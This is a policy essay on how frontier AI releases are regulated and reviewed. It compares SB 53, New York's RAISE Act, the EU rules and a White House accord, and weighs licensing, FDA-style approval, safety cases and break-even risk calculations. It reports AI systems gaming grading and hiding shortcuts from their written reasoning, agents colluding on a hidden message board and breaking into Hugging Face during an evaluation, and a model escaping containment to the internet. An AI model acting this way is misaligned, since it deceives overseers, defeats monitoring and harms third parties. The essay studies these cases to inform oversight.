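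The original text gave no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by then. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards exist, and Stan points out that they have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a new model the next day without breaking any commitment.

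Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). The question is a good one, although Schellman sells this kind of service and would benefit from stricter requirements for the firms that provide it. The companies will choose their own auditors. Michael Power's argument about auditing also applies here, because the auditors' task is to assess whether a company's controls are working. An auditor could truthfully report that all of them worked as designed without considering whether the company should have released the model.

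Federal officials can examine some models before release under a separate executive order of 2 June 2026. Newsday (2026) reports that the government may vet the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month, if the developer agrees. In September a coalition asked Trump to release the confidential framework for these reviews, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The reviews may be good, but outsiders cannot tell what officials look for or what happens when they find it.

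### How the four arrangements compare

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Act and code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties start above $500 million in revenue | Frontier models; same revenue threshold for most duties | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Training or deploying frontier models |
| Document | Framework, and a report by release | Safety plan and transparency report | Framework, and a Model Report to the AI Office | Internal and external audit reports to the board |
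| Standard | Follow your own framework | Similar to SB 53 | Risks acceptable by the company's own criteria | Controls work as intended |
| Review body | None before release | New state office, without power to approve | AI Office, without power to approve | Auditor hired by the company, and its board |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |
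| What it demands | Disclosure | Disclosure | Acceptable risk | Working controls |

The difference in penalties is large enough to affect a company's decision. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would gain $100 million by skipping an assessment that its framework requires and releasing a model a month early. If California were certain to catch the developer and fine it $1 million, the developer would still be $99 million ahead. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so a one-in-six chance of paying it would cancel the gain. Bad publicity might deter the company more than California's fine would, and one release could involve several violations. Regulators also seldom impose the maximum. Even so, a company that considered only the American fines would have little reason to delay.

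### Who decides that a model is safe enough

Developers publish most of their evidence in system cards or model cards, reports that accompany a new model and can run to hundreds of pages. SB 53 accepts these as transparency reports and has probably led developers to publish them sooner. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. In California, a large developer can no longer release a model before publishing its report unless it is sharing the model mainly for development or evaluation.

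Recent documents from the three companies differ in what they report, but in each case the developer made the judgement.

| Developer and model | Judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Had not crossed the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons | The company's assessment of the model's capabilities |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Did not sabotage safety monitoring | Tests designed to tempt it to do so |
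| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity | No definitive proof; OpenAI could not rule it out |

Anthropic has one threshold for known kinds of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for new kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, agreed with Anthropic's judgement on Mythos but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. This is a serious limitation, because a threshold is only useful if the company notices that a model is approaching it.

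Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that, in rare cases during training, the model tried to game its grading. It also describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer that wanted only to appear compliant would have had little reason to publish such unflattering results. The rise in unmentioned shortcuts also makes favourable test results harder to interpret, because evaluators often rely on a model's written reasoning to work out what it is trying to do.

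OpenAI cautiously placed GPT-5.3-Codex in the stricter category, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate cyberattacks from start to finish. Such decisions are evidence that developers don't always interpret their own tests in the most convenient way. They also restrict developers less than they may seem to, because a model that crosses a threshold usually needs more safeguards, much as under Canada's impact levels, but can still go on sale.

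Outside evaluators, including the research group METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, have tested some models before release. Their involvement makes a report more credible, but they depend on the developer for access and time, and they cannot block a release. In the United States, nobody outside the company had a general power to block the release of any of the three models. In Europe, the Commission could at most have asked the company to withdraw a model or restrict its use.

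### A dispute over what OpenAI had promised

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to a dispute over SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, *Fortune* reported in February 2026. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) for a model rated "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

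OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on indirect measures. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

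OpenAI was in an even stronger position than the employers Lauren Edelman studied, because it both wrote and interpreted the ambiguous rule. It could have clarified the framework before the release and published its reasons, as SB 53 allows, and its explanation is less convincing because it didn't. But the critics' case depends on a contested reading of a company document, and the attorney general might reasonably hesitate to spend months in court over a fine of at most $1 million per violation.

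The dispute also gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks. As with New York's drone policy, outsiders can easily tell when a company breaks a specific promise, such as one to run a particular test before every release, but they probably can't tell when it breaks a promise to do "appropriate" testing. SB 53 doesn't prevent this vagueness because it sets no minimum level of detail.

A much more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The transparency report required by SB 53 would not have prevented this, because developers do not have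 to publish one until they make a model available to others.

It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, except in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. Lawyers could argue about whether the hidden message board met that definition. A legislator who knew only that the law requires incident reports would probably have assumed that it covered hundreds of AI agents attacking another company.

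On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. SB 53 leaves the question of whether safeguards are good enough to each company's framework. The suit puts that question to a court, which has yet to decide it. If the state wins, the threat of liability after an incident may influence developers more than any document they must publish before release.

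### OpenAI's pauses and new reviews

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the months after the break-in. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

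*Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes what OpenAI changed. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. An ordinary system card can list test results and leave readers to decide what they imply, but a safety case has to state its conclusion and connect each piece of evidence to it, so a reviewer can see which step is weak. For example, the argument that a model cannot escape might rest on its having no internet access, on monitors that would detect an attempt, and on tests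 in which it failed to escape. A reviewer who learned that a similar model had found a way online would know that the first of these had failed, and could ask whether the other two were enough.

OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The earlier review is probably more valuable because it happens before hundreds of engineers rely on the model. ICE and the Californian cities, by contrast, mostly reviewed tools already in use. But OpenAI writes the safety cases, appoints the reviewers and decides what counts as safe enough. None of its published commitments requires it to weigh a model's benefits against the remaining risk.

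The pauses are good evidence that internal review can constrain a developer. A company that stops work on its most capable models for eleven days loses expensive computing time and some of its lead over competitors. If the reviews had been for show, managers would have had good reason to fix the problem quietly and keep training. Somebody at OpenAI evidently had the authority to stop the work and used it for a stated safety reason. Anthropic made a comparable choice in April 2026, when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

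The number of publicly known pauses does not show how often managers stop work when reviewers find serious problems. Suppose the public saw OpenAI pause work twice in a year because of its reviewers' objections. If the reviewers had found serious problems ten times, they would have prevailed in 20% of cases. If they had found only two, they would have prevailed in all of them. To calculate the rate, an outsider would need a record of every serious objection and what managers did about it, and no American law requires a developer to publish one.

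The two pauses are also unusual cases. Both came after something had gone wrong, and by August OpenAI was under intense scrutiny over Hugging Face, so outside pressure may have contributed as much as its own procedures. It is harder for a reviewer to stop a model that has passed most of its tests and has not yet harmed anyone. Both pauses were temporary, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. They interrupted training and testing, so they do not show that the company would cancel the release of a finished product after announcing its date.

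### Employees' doubts

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

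The report does not state how many employees hold these views or how much they know about the tests, and worried employees are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a journalist. Still, these employees have seen evidence that outside reviewers have not. The models may remain unreleased because internal review is working, because the companies have not finished them, or because the companies cannot yet afford to run them for millions of customers.

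OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The July break-in supports this point, since the agents did their damage during an evaluation.

Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Under SB 53, a company that did so would not have to publish a transparency report, because it would not have deployed the model. Its framework would still have to address the risks of internal use, including a model evading oversight, and the company would send the state a confidential summary of its assessments. The public would therefore know less about these models than about released ones, even though they are the models that most worry the companies' staff.

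Employees can take such concerns to the attorney general. SB 53 protects them from retaliation if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents and they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk puts the public in specific and substantial danger. Engineers with other duties must rely on California's general whistleblower law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of reports from employees covered by SB 53.

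## Designing a harm-benefit test for capable AI

Several proposals go further than current rules and would require developers to get permission, or meet a fixed condition, before they go ahead. Most set a maximum risk or a list of requirements rather than weighing harm against benefit.

### Licences before use

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose making high-risk AI unlawful until its provider has justified it to a public authority. The provider would have to show that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The public could read the justification or a summary of it.

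This licensing scheme does not weigh harms against benefits, since a very useful system that failed on accuracy would not get a licence. Benefits matter mainly because a licence covers particular purposes. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research that used machine learning to find tremors in people's mouse movements months before they searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease. An authority could license doctors to use such signs for early diagnosis, and forbid their use by companies that would discriminate against the people identified. That works for a system with one purpose. A general-purpose model might draw the same inference for a doctor or an insurer, and the authority would have to judge whether the developer could tell them apart.

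Malgieri and Pasquale's best practical argument is that a regulator that acts late may have to choose between two harms. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, which distressed many users who had come to depend on them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but that it should never have faced that choice. They don't specify the exact grounds for refusing a licence or the resources a regulator would need.

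Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, concentrate on the most capable models. Some of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They consider requiring a licence to deploy such a model widely, and possibly one to develop it, since thieves could steal a model before release and staff often use it internally first. Their scheme has four levels of assessed risk:

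| Assessment | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| No severe risk | Release without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | Release with close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | Release with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | Not release |

According to a footnote, the decision to deploy should also take benefits into account. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be excessive for the models that existed then, and wanted to reserve it for activities where the potential harm was very large and other rules seemed inadequate.

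### Approval modelled on medicines

In October 2026, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026). *Certified Safe* (2024) had already set out a detailed scheme for approving frontier models. It cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement to the US Senate that his company supported licensing with "pre-deployment risk assessments".

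Drug approval is the nearest existing model for a real harm-benefit test. A company tries a drug on a small group, then runs larger trials that compare patients who take it with patients who don't. FDA staff examine the trial data themselves and approve the drug for a stated use if its benefits outweigh its risks. Suppose a drug prevents 100 heart attacks and causes 20 serious bleeds among 10,000 patients. The reviewers have both figures from the same trial, and the benefits and harms affect the same kind of patient.

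No trial could weigh all the harms of a frontier model against its benefits. Users would get many of the benefits, but a catastrophe could hit people who had never used the model. A trial with 10,000 users might show how much time the model saved them, but it would probably reveal nothing about the risk of a rare disaster.

Two American proposals adopt the idea of permission but don't require weighing harms against benefits. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. The act would require independent safety testing before use or deployment and ban the most dangerous systems. Under *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), government agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level, as they already do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners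 would work inside the developers to check the safeguards.

### Safety cases as a legal standard

OpenAI writes safety cases voluntarily, but a law could make one a condition of release. Britain did this for offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

British law also requires operators to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". An operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. If a new valve would prevent £1 million of expected harm, the operator would probably have to install it if it cost £1.5 million, but not if it cost £50 million. This harm-benefit test applies to each safeguard, so nobody has to decide whether drilling for oil is worthwhile overall. It would suit AI quite well, because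 the effect of one more month of testing is easier to estimate than the total value of a model.

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main arguments a developer could make in an AI safety case. A developer might argue that its model is unable to cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Inability is the easiest of these for an outsider to check, but developers will no longer be able to argue it as their models become more capable.

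A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. It also found that the people preparing the document had assumed the aircraft was safe, because Nimrods had been flying for 30 years, and had written it to confirm that assumption.

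### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

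*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman's essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a critical commentary with the same title as the essay, says this amounts to having no limits. That is a little harsh, because the essay does tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, but a condition that nobody has defined or agreed to enforce cannot stop a release.

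Their suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or part of a word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 2.3 for a perplexity of 10.

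Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. These include that it measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and misses the gains from later reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

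Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will learn to act against people's intentions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), summarizing Anthropic's reply, notes that developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

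These additions would make a limit harder to cheat, but a capability measure still can't show whether a particular release is worthwhile. It would be more useful for deciding which models need a full review.

### The proposals and the problems of older regimes

City councils, regulators and federal agencies have struggled with sponsors who write their own justifications, new versions that pass under old approvals, diffuse harms, overloaded reviewers, and refusals that are rare or easily reversed. The table shows how far each proposal deals with these problems.

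| Proposal | Who writes the case | New versions | Diffuse harms | Reviewers | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malgieri and Pasquale | Provider | Audits and renewals | Some, such as discrimination | Licence fees; staff not estimated | Yes, on grounds not yet settled |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Developer, with outside testing | New assessment before large updates | Mostly outside its scope | Government recruits experts | Yes, for severe risks |
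| Medicines model | Company, but regulator checks the data | New approval for major changes | Mostly missed by trials | Large expert staff | Yes, before any sale |
| Safety case | Operator | Revised case for major changes | Only if the law requires it | Depends on the regulator | Yes, if the regulator must accept the case |
| OpenAI's limits | Not settled | New proof at each threshold | Not addressed | None named | No sanction named |

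In every detailed scheme, the sponsor writes the first draft of the harm-benefit justification. The FDA has an advantage because its staff can reanalyse the data instead of relying on the company's summary. The equivalent for AI would be to give reviewers access to the model itself, with enough time and computing power to run their own tests. Anderljung and colleagues warn that shallow outside testing gives false assurance.

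An approval granted to an old version of a product can fit a new version badly. The US regulator approved Boeing's 737 MAX as a variant of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Boeing made a piece of flight-control software more powerful late in development, and key officials did not know. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues suggest a lighter reassessment before each large update and another about every three months, which would at least give reviewers a regular chance to notice such a change.

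Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal does the most to address diffuse harms. They observe that jobs and growth are far easier to quantify than the effects of discrimination or disinformation. Their scheme avoids this difficulty by making non-discrimination a requirement instead of weighing discrimination against benefits. But a list of requirements covers only the harms its drafters thought of. A model could meet all five requirements even if millions of people gradually became worse at checking facts because they relied on it.

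None of the schemes includes a convincing estimate of the staff it would need. If ten developers each released six major versions a year, and reviewing each one carefully took eight experts three months, the regulator would need 120 full-time experts, about twice OIRA's staff.

### Where the comparison fails

Some of the difficulty is new. Federal regulatory analyses in the 1990s took three years on average, but a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. A model can also become more capable after approval even if its developer doesn't change it, because users find better ways to instruct it or connect it to new tools.

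A general-purpose model's many uses also make its benefits and harms hard to weigh. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would regulate applications by default under each industry's existing laws. This makes weighing much easier, because a health regulator, for example, can compare a diagnostic tool with what doctors already do. The approach doesn't help with a model that escapes its developer's control or teaches someone to make a weapon, because those harms don't belong to any one industry.

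When a mistake is permanent, waiting for more information has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits. Chicago could switch off its gunshot microphones when it lost confidence in them, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies, and no regulator can undo a pandemic.

The developer is also often the only organisation that understands a model well. FDA reviewers work from the same science as the companies they regulate, and much of what they need to know is in textbooks, but only a few hundred people at a handful of companies understand the newest models. Dangerous capabilities may appear that even they didn't expect, so a regulator can't solve the problem just by making developers hand over everything they know.

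### A break-even probability

A break-even calculation shows how strict a harm-benefit test would be. Suppose that releasing a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but could, with probability *p*, cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected net benefit is $20 billion − *p* × $10 trillion. This is zero when *p* is 0.002, so the release passes only if the probability of disaster is below 0.2%, or one in 500.

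Experience alone can hardly establish that. If every release carried a 0.2% risk, the chance of *n* releases in a row without a disaster would be 0.998 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% at about 1,500 releases. A reviewer who wanted 95% confidence that the risk was below 0.2% would therefore need about 1,500 comparable releases without a disaster, which would take 75 years at 20 releases a year. Twenty releases without a disaster would rule out only risks above about 14%, 70 times the break-even figure.

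| Feared loss | Break-even risk | Clean releases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 2% | About 150 |
| $10 trillion | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| $100 trillion | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

If the risk were 0.2% per release, collecting this evidence over 1,500 releases would cause an average of three disasters and $30 trillion in losses. The releases would not really be comparable either, because each generation of models can do things the last one could not. Treating weaker models' clean record as evidence that a stronger model is safe would be like treating 30 years of Nimrod flights as evidence that the aircraft was safe.

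The $20 billion may also overstate the benefit of releasing now. If the developer could spend a few months adding safeguards and still deliver $18 billion of the benefit, releasing now gains only $2 billion. That is worthwhile only if waiting would reduce the chance of disaster by less than 0.02 percentage points. Berkeley's test of alternatives follows the same logic, and a law for AI should include such a test, since the choice is seldom between releasing now and never releasing.

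The developer's break-even point is different. Suppose it would earn $5 billion from the release and could lose at most $1 trillion, the value of the whole company. It would gain, on average, from any release with a risk below 0.5%. If the risk is between 0.2% and 0.5%, even an entirely honest developer would have reason to release a model that everyone else has reason to stop.

Critics could fairly object that the $10 trillion is a guess and that no sum represents human extinction. Both objections support a fixed maximum for the worst risks. A supporter of release could argue that refusing one model prevents little because a rival will soon launch something just as dangerous. That fits the approach of Anderljung and colleagues, who count only the risk that access to a model adds. But if every developer reasons this way, none will wait. Altman and Brockman give much the same reason for wanting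 shared rules.

### What indirect evidence can supply

Regulators license nuclear reactors without a long record of meltdowns. Engineers divide an accident into steps, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing, and estimate the probability of each step from tests and operating records, which include enough pump failures to count.

A safety case for AI can use the same approach. Suppose a disaster requires a model to attempt something harmful (10%), its monitors to miss the attempt (5%), and staff to fail to shut it down in time (10%). Multiplying the three gives 0.05%, a quarter of the break-even risk. Evaluators can gather useful evidence on each step, for example by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitors catch, or by timing a shutdown.

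The multiplication is valid only if the second and third figures still hold once the earlier steps have happened. A model capable enough to plan a serious attack may also be good at hiding it. If the monitors missed half of such attempts and staff failed to stop half of those in time, the risk would be 2.5%, more than 12 times the break-even figure. In Google's accidental experiment, training a model not to discuss its shortcuts made undisclosed shortcuts more common, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

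The argument itself may also be wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in a 2010 article on very unlikely catastrophes. Suppose reviewers are 99% sure the 0.05% estimate is sound, and think the true risk would be 20% if it were not. Their overall estimate should be 0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.25%, so the release fails the test almost entirely because of the 1% doubt about the reasoning.

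Indirect evidence is therefore better at showing that a model is too dangerous than that it is safe enough. The break-in at Hugging Face proved that containment could fail, but a month without another incident would have been very weak evidence that containment worked. The strongest evidence of safety is that a model can't perform some step needed to cause the harm, even with skilled testers' help. If a developer lacks that evidence, nobody can honestly certify a risk of 0.2%.

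A law could still make good use of the calculation by requiring the developer to publish the break-even risk, list the steps that lead to disaster, and give its evidence for each. A reviewer could then refuse permission because one step lacked support, without producing a separate estimate of the total risk.

### Independent authors and funded reviewers

The most direct remedy for a biased document is to have someone other than the developer write it. A regulator could choose the writers and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. But the writers would need months to learn what the developer's staff already know, and each outsider with access to the model adds to the risk of theft. A cheaper arrangement would let the developer write the case for release and pay an independent team to write the case against it. Reviewers would then have a document from people with a strong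 incentive to find weaknesses in the developer's argument.

Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that fees could pay for the reviewers as well. Companies' fees already cover a large part of the cost of the FDA's drug reviews. The danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk is greater if the industry runs the regulator. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, AI companies and the US government could soon agree on a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Such a body could pay high salaries and hire quickly. Legislators could reduce the danger of capture by fixing the fees in law, so that they don't depend on the reviewers' decisions, and by making reviewers wait before taking a job at a developer. Anderljung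 and colleagues recommend such waiting periods, but the wait would also deter some of the few people qualified for the work.

Placing examiners inside a company gives them better information, but not necessarily more power. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Examiners at an AI developer would need the authority to halt a release themselves.

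Any serious review delays benefits. If the model's $20 billion in benefits would arrive evenly over one year before a successor replaced it, a three-month review would cost $5 billion. The review would be worth that if it reduced the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by at least 0.05 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for a model near a dangerous threshold, but not for one that is no more capable than those already on sale.

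Review also favours large firms. A $50 million application would take 0.25% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half for one that earns $100 million. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people, but they admit that a start-up can build something very risky. Requiring review based on a system's capability, and helping small applicants with public money, would deal with both problems better than exempting small firms.

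### Reapproval and expiry

New York's police applied an old camera policy to a much more capable robot dog, and AI developers could do something similar unless a law defined which changes need a new approval. Those changes could include a large rise in capability, access to new tools, weaker safeguards and a new group of users. Connecting two approved systems should count too, because reviewers who look at one product at a time can miss the combination, as San Diego's Flock Nova showed.

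The law should measure change from the last version that reviewers approved. Suppose a new review is required only when a capability score rises by 5%, and a developer releases ten updates that each raise it by 4%. If each update is compared with the one before it, none needs a review, although the score rises by 48% in total. A strict rule might lead developers to put off small security fixes to avoid the paperwork, so reviewers could let urgent fixes go ahead and examine them afterwards.

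If permission to deploy a model expires, the developer has to show that the model still deserves approval, rather than the regulator having to argue for its withdrawal. But by then hospitals and businesses may depend on the model, so the regulator may move the deadline, as San Diego's council did with a similar one. Expiry could instead bar new customers and give existing ones a fixed time to switch to another model. An expiry date can't work for published weights, so reviewers should demand much stronger evidence before allowing their release.

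### Publishing refusals and using AI to review

A regulator could publish every refusal, withdrawal and condition, with its reasons. Outsiders would then know how often reviewers had objected and what had happened next. They cannot learn this from the public record of OpenAI's two pauses. Publicity would also increase a sponsor's loss from refusal and so deter weak applications. In the earlier example of city departments, if that loss rose from 3 to 6 units, reviewers would need to catch only 25% of bad projects, instead of 40%, to deter them.

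Criminals might learn what a model can do from the reasons for a refusal, so the regulator would have to withhold some details. Reviewers might also hesitate to refuse if the announcement could reduce a company's value by billions. Publishing the number of objections immediately and the full reasons a few months later would ease both problems, but the public would have to wait for the reasons.

AI could help a small staff check very long documents. Suppose a safety case makes 2,000 factual claims, 20 of them false, and an AI reviewer flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It would flag 18 false claims and 99 true ones, so the staff would have 117 to check instead of 2,000.

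The two false claims it missed might be the most important. A developer with the same reviewing model could rewrite its document until the model flagged nothing, without making the AI any safer. The regulator could use several models and keep secret which ones. But the best reviewing models will probably come from the few companies whose releases the regulator has to judge, and a model may miss the same problems as the one under review. Reviewers should therefore use AI to find claims that people can check, and leave the decision to somebody who can explain it in public.
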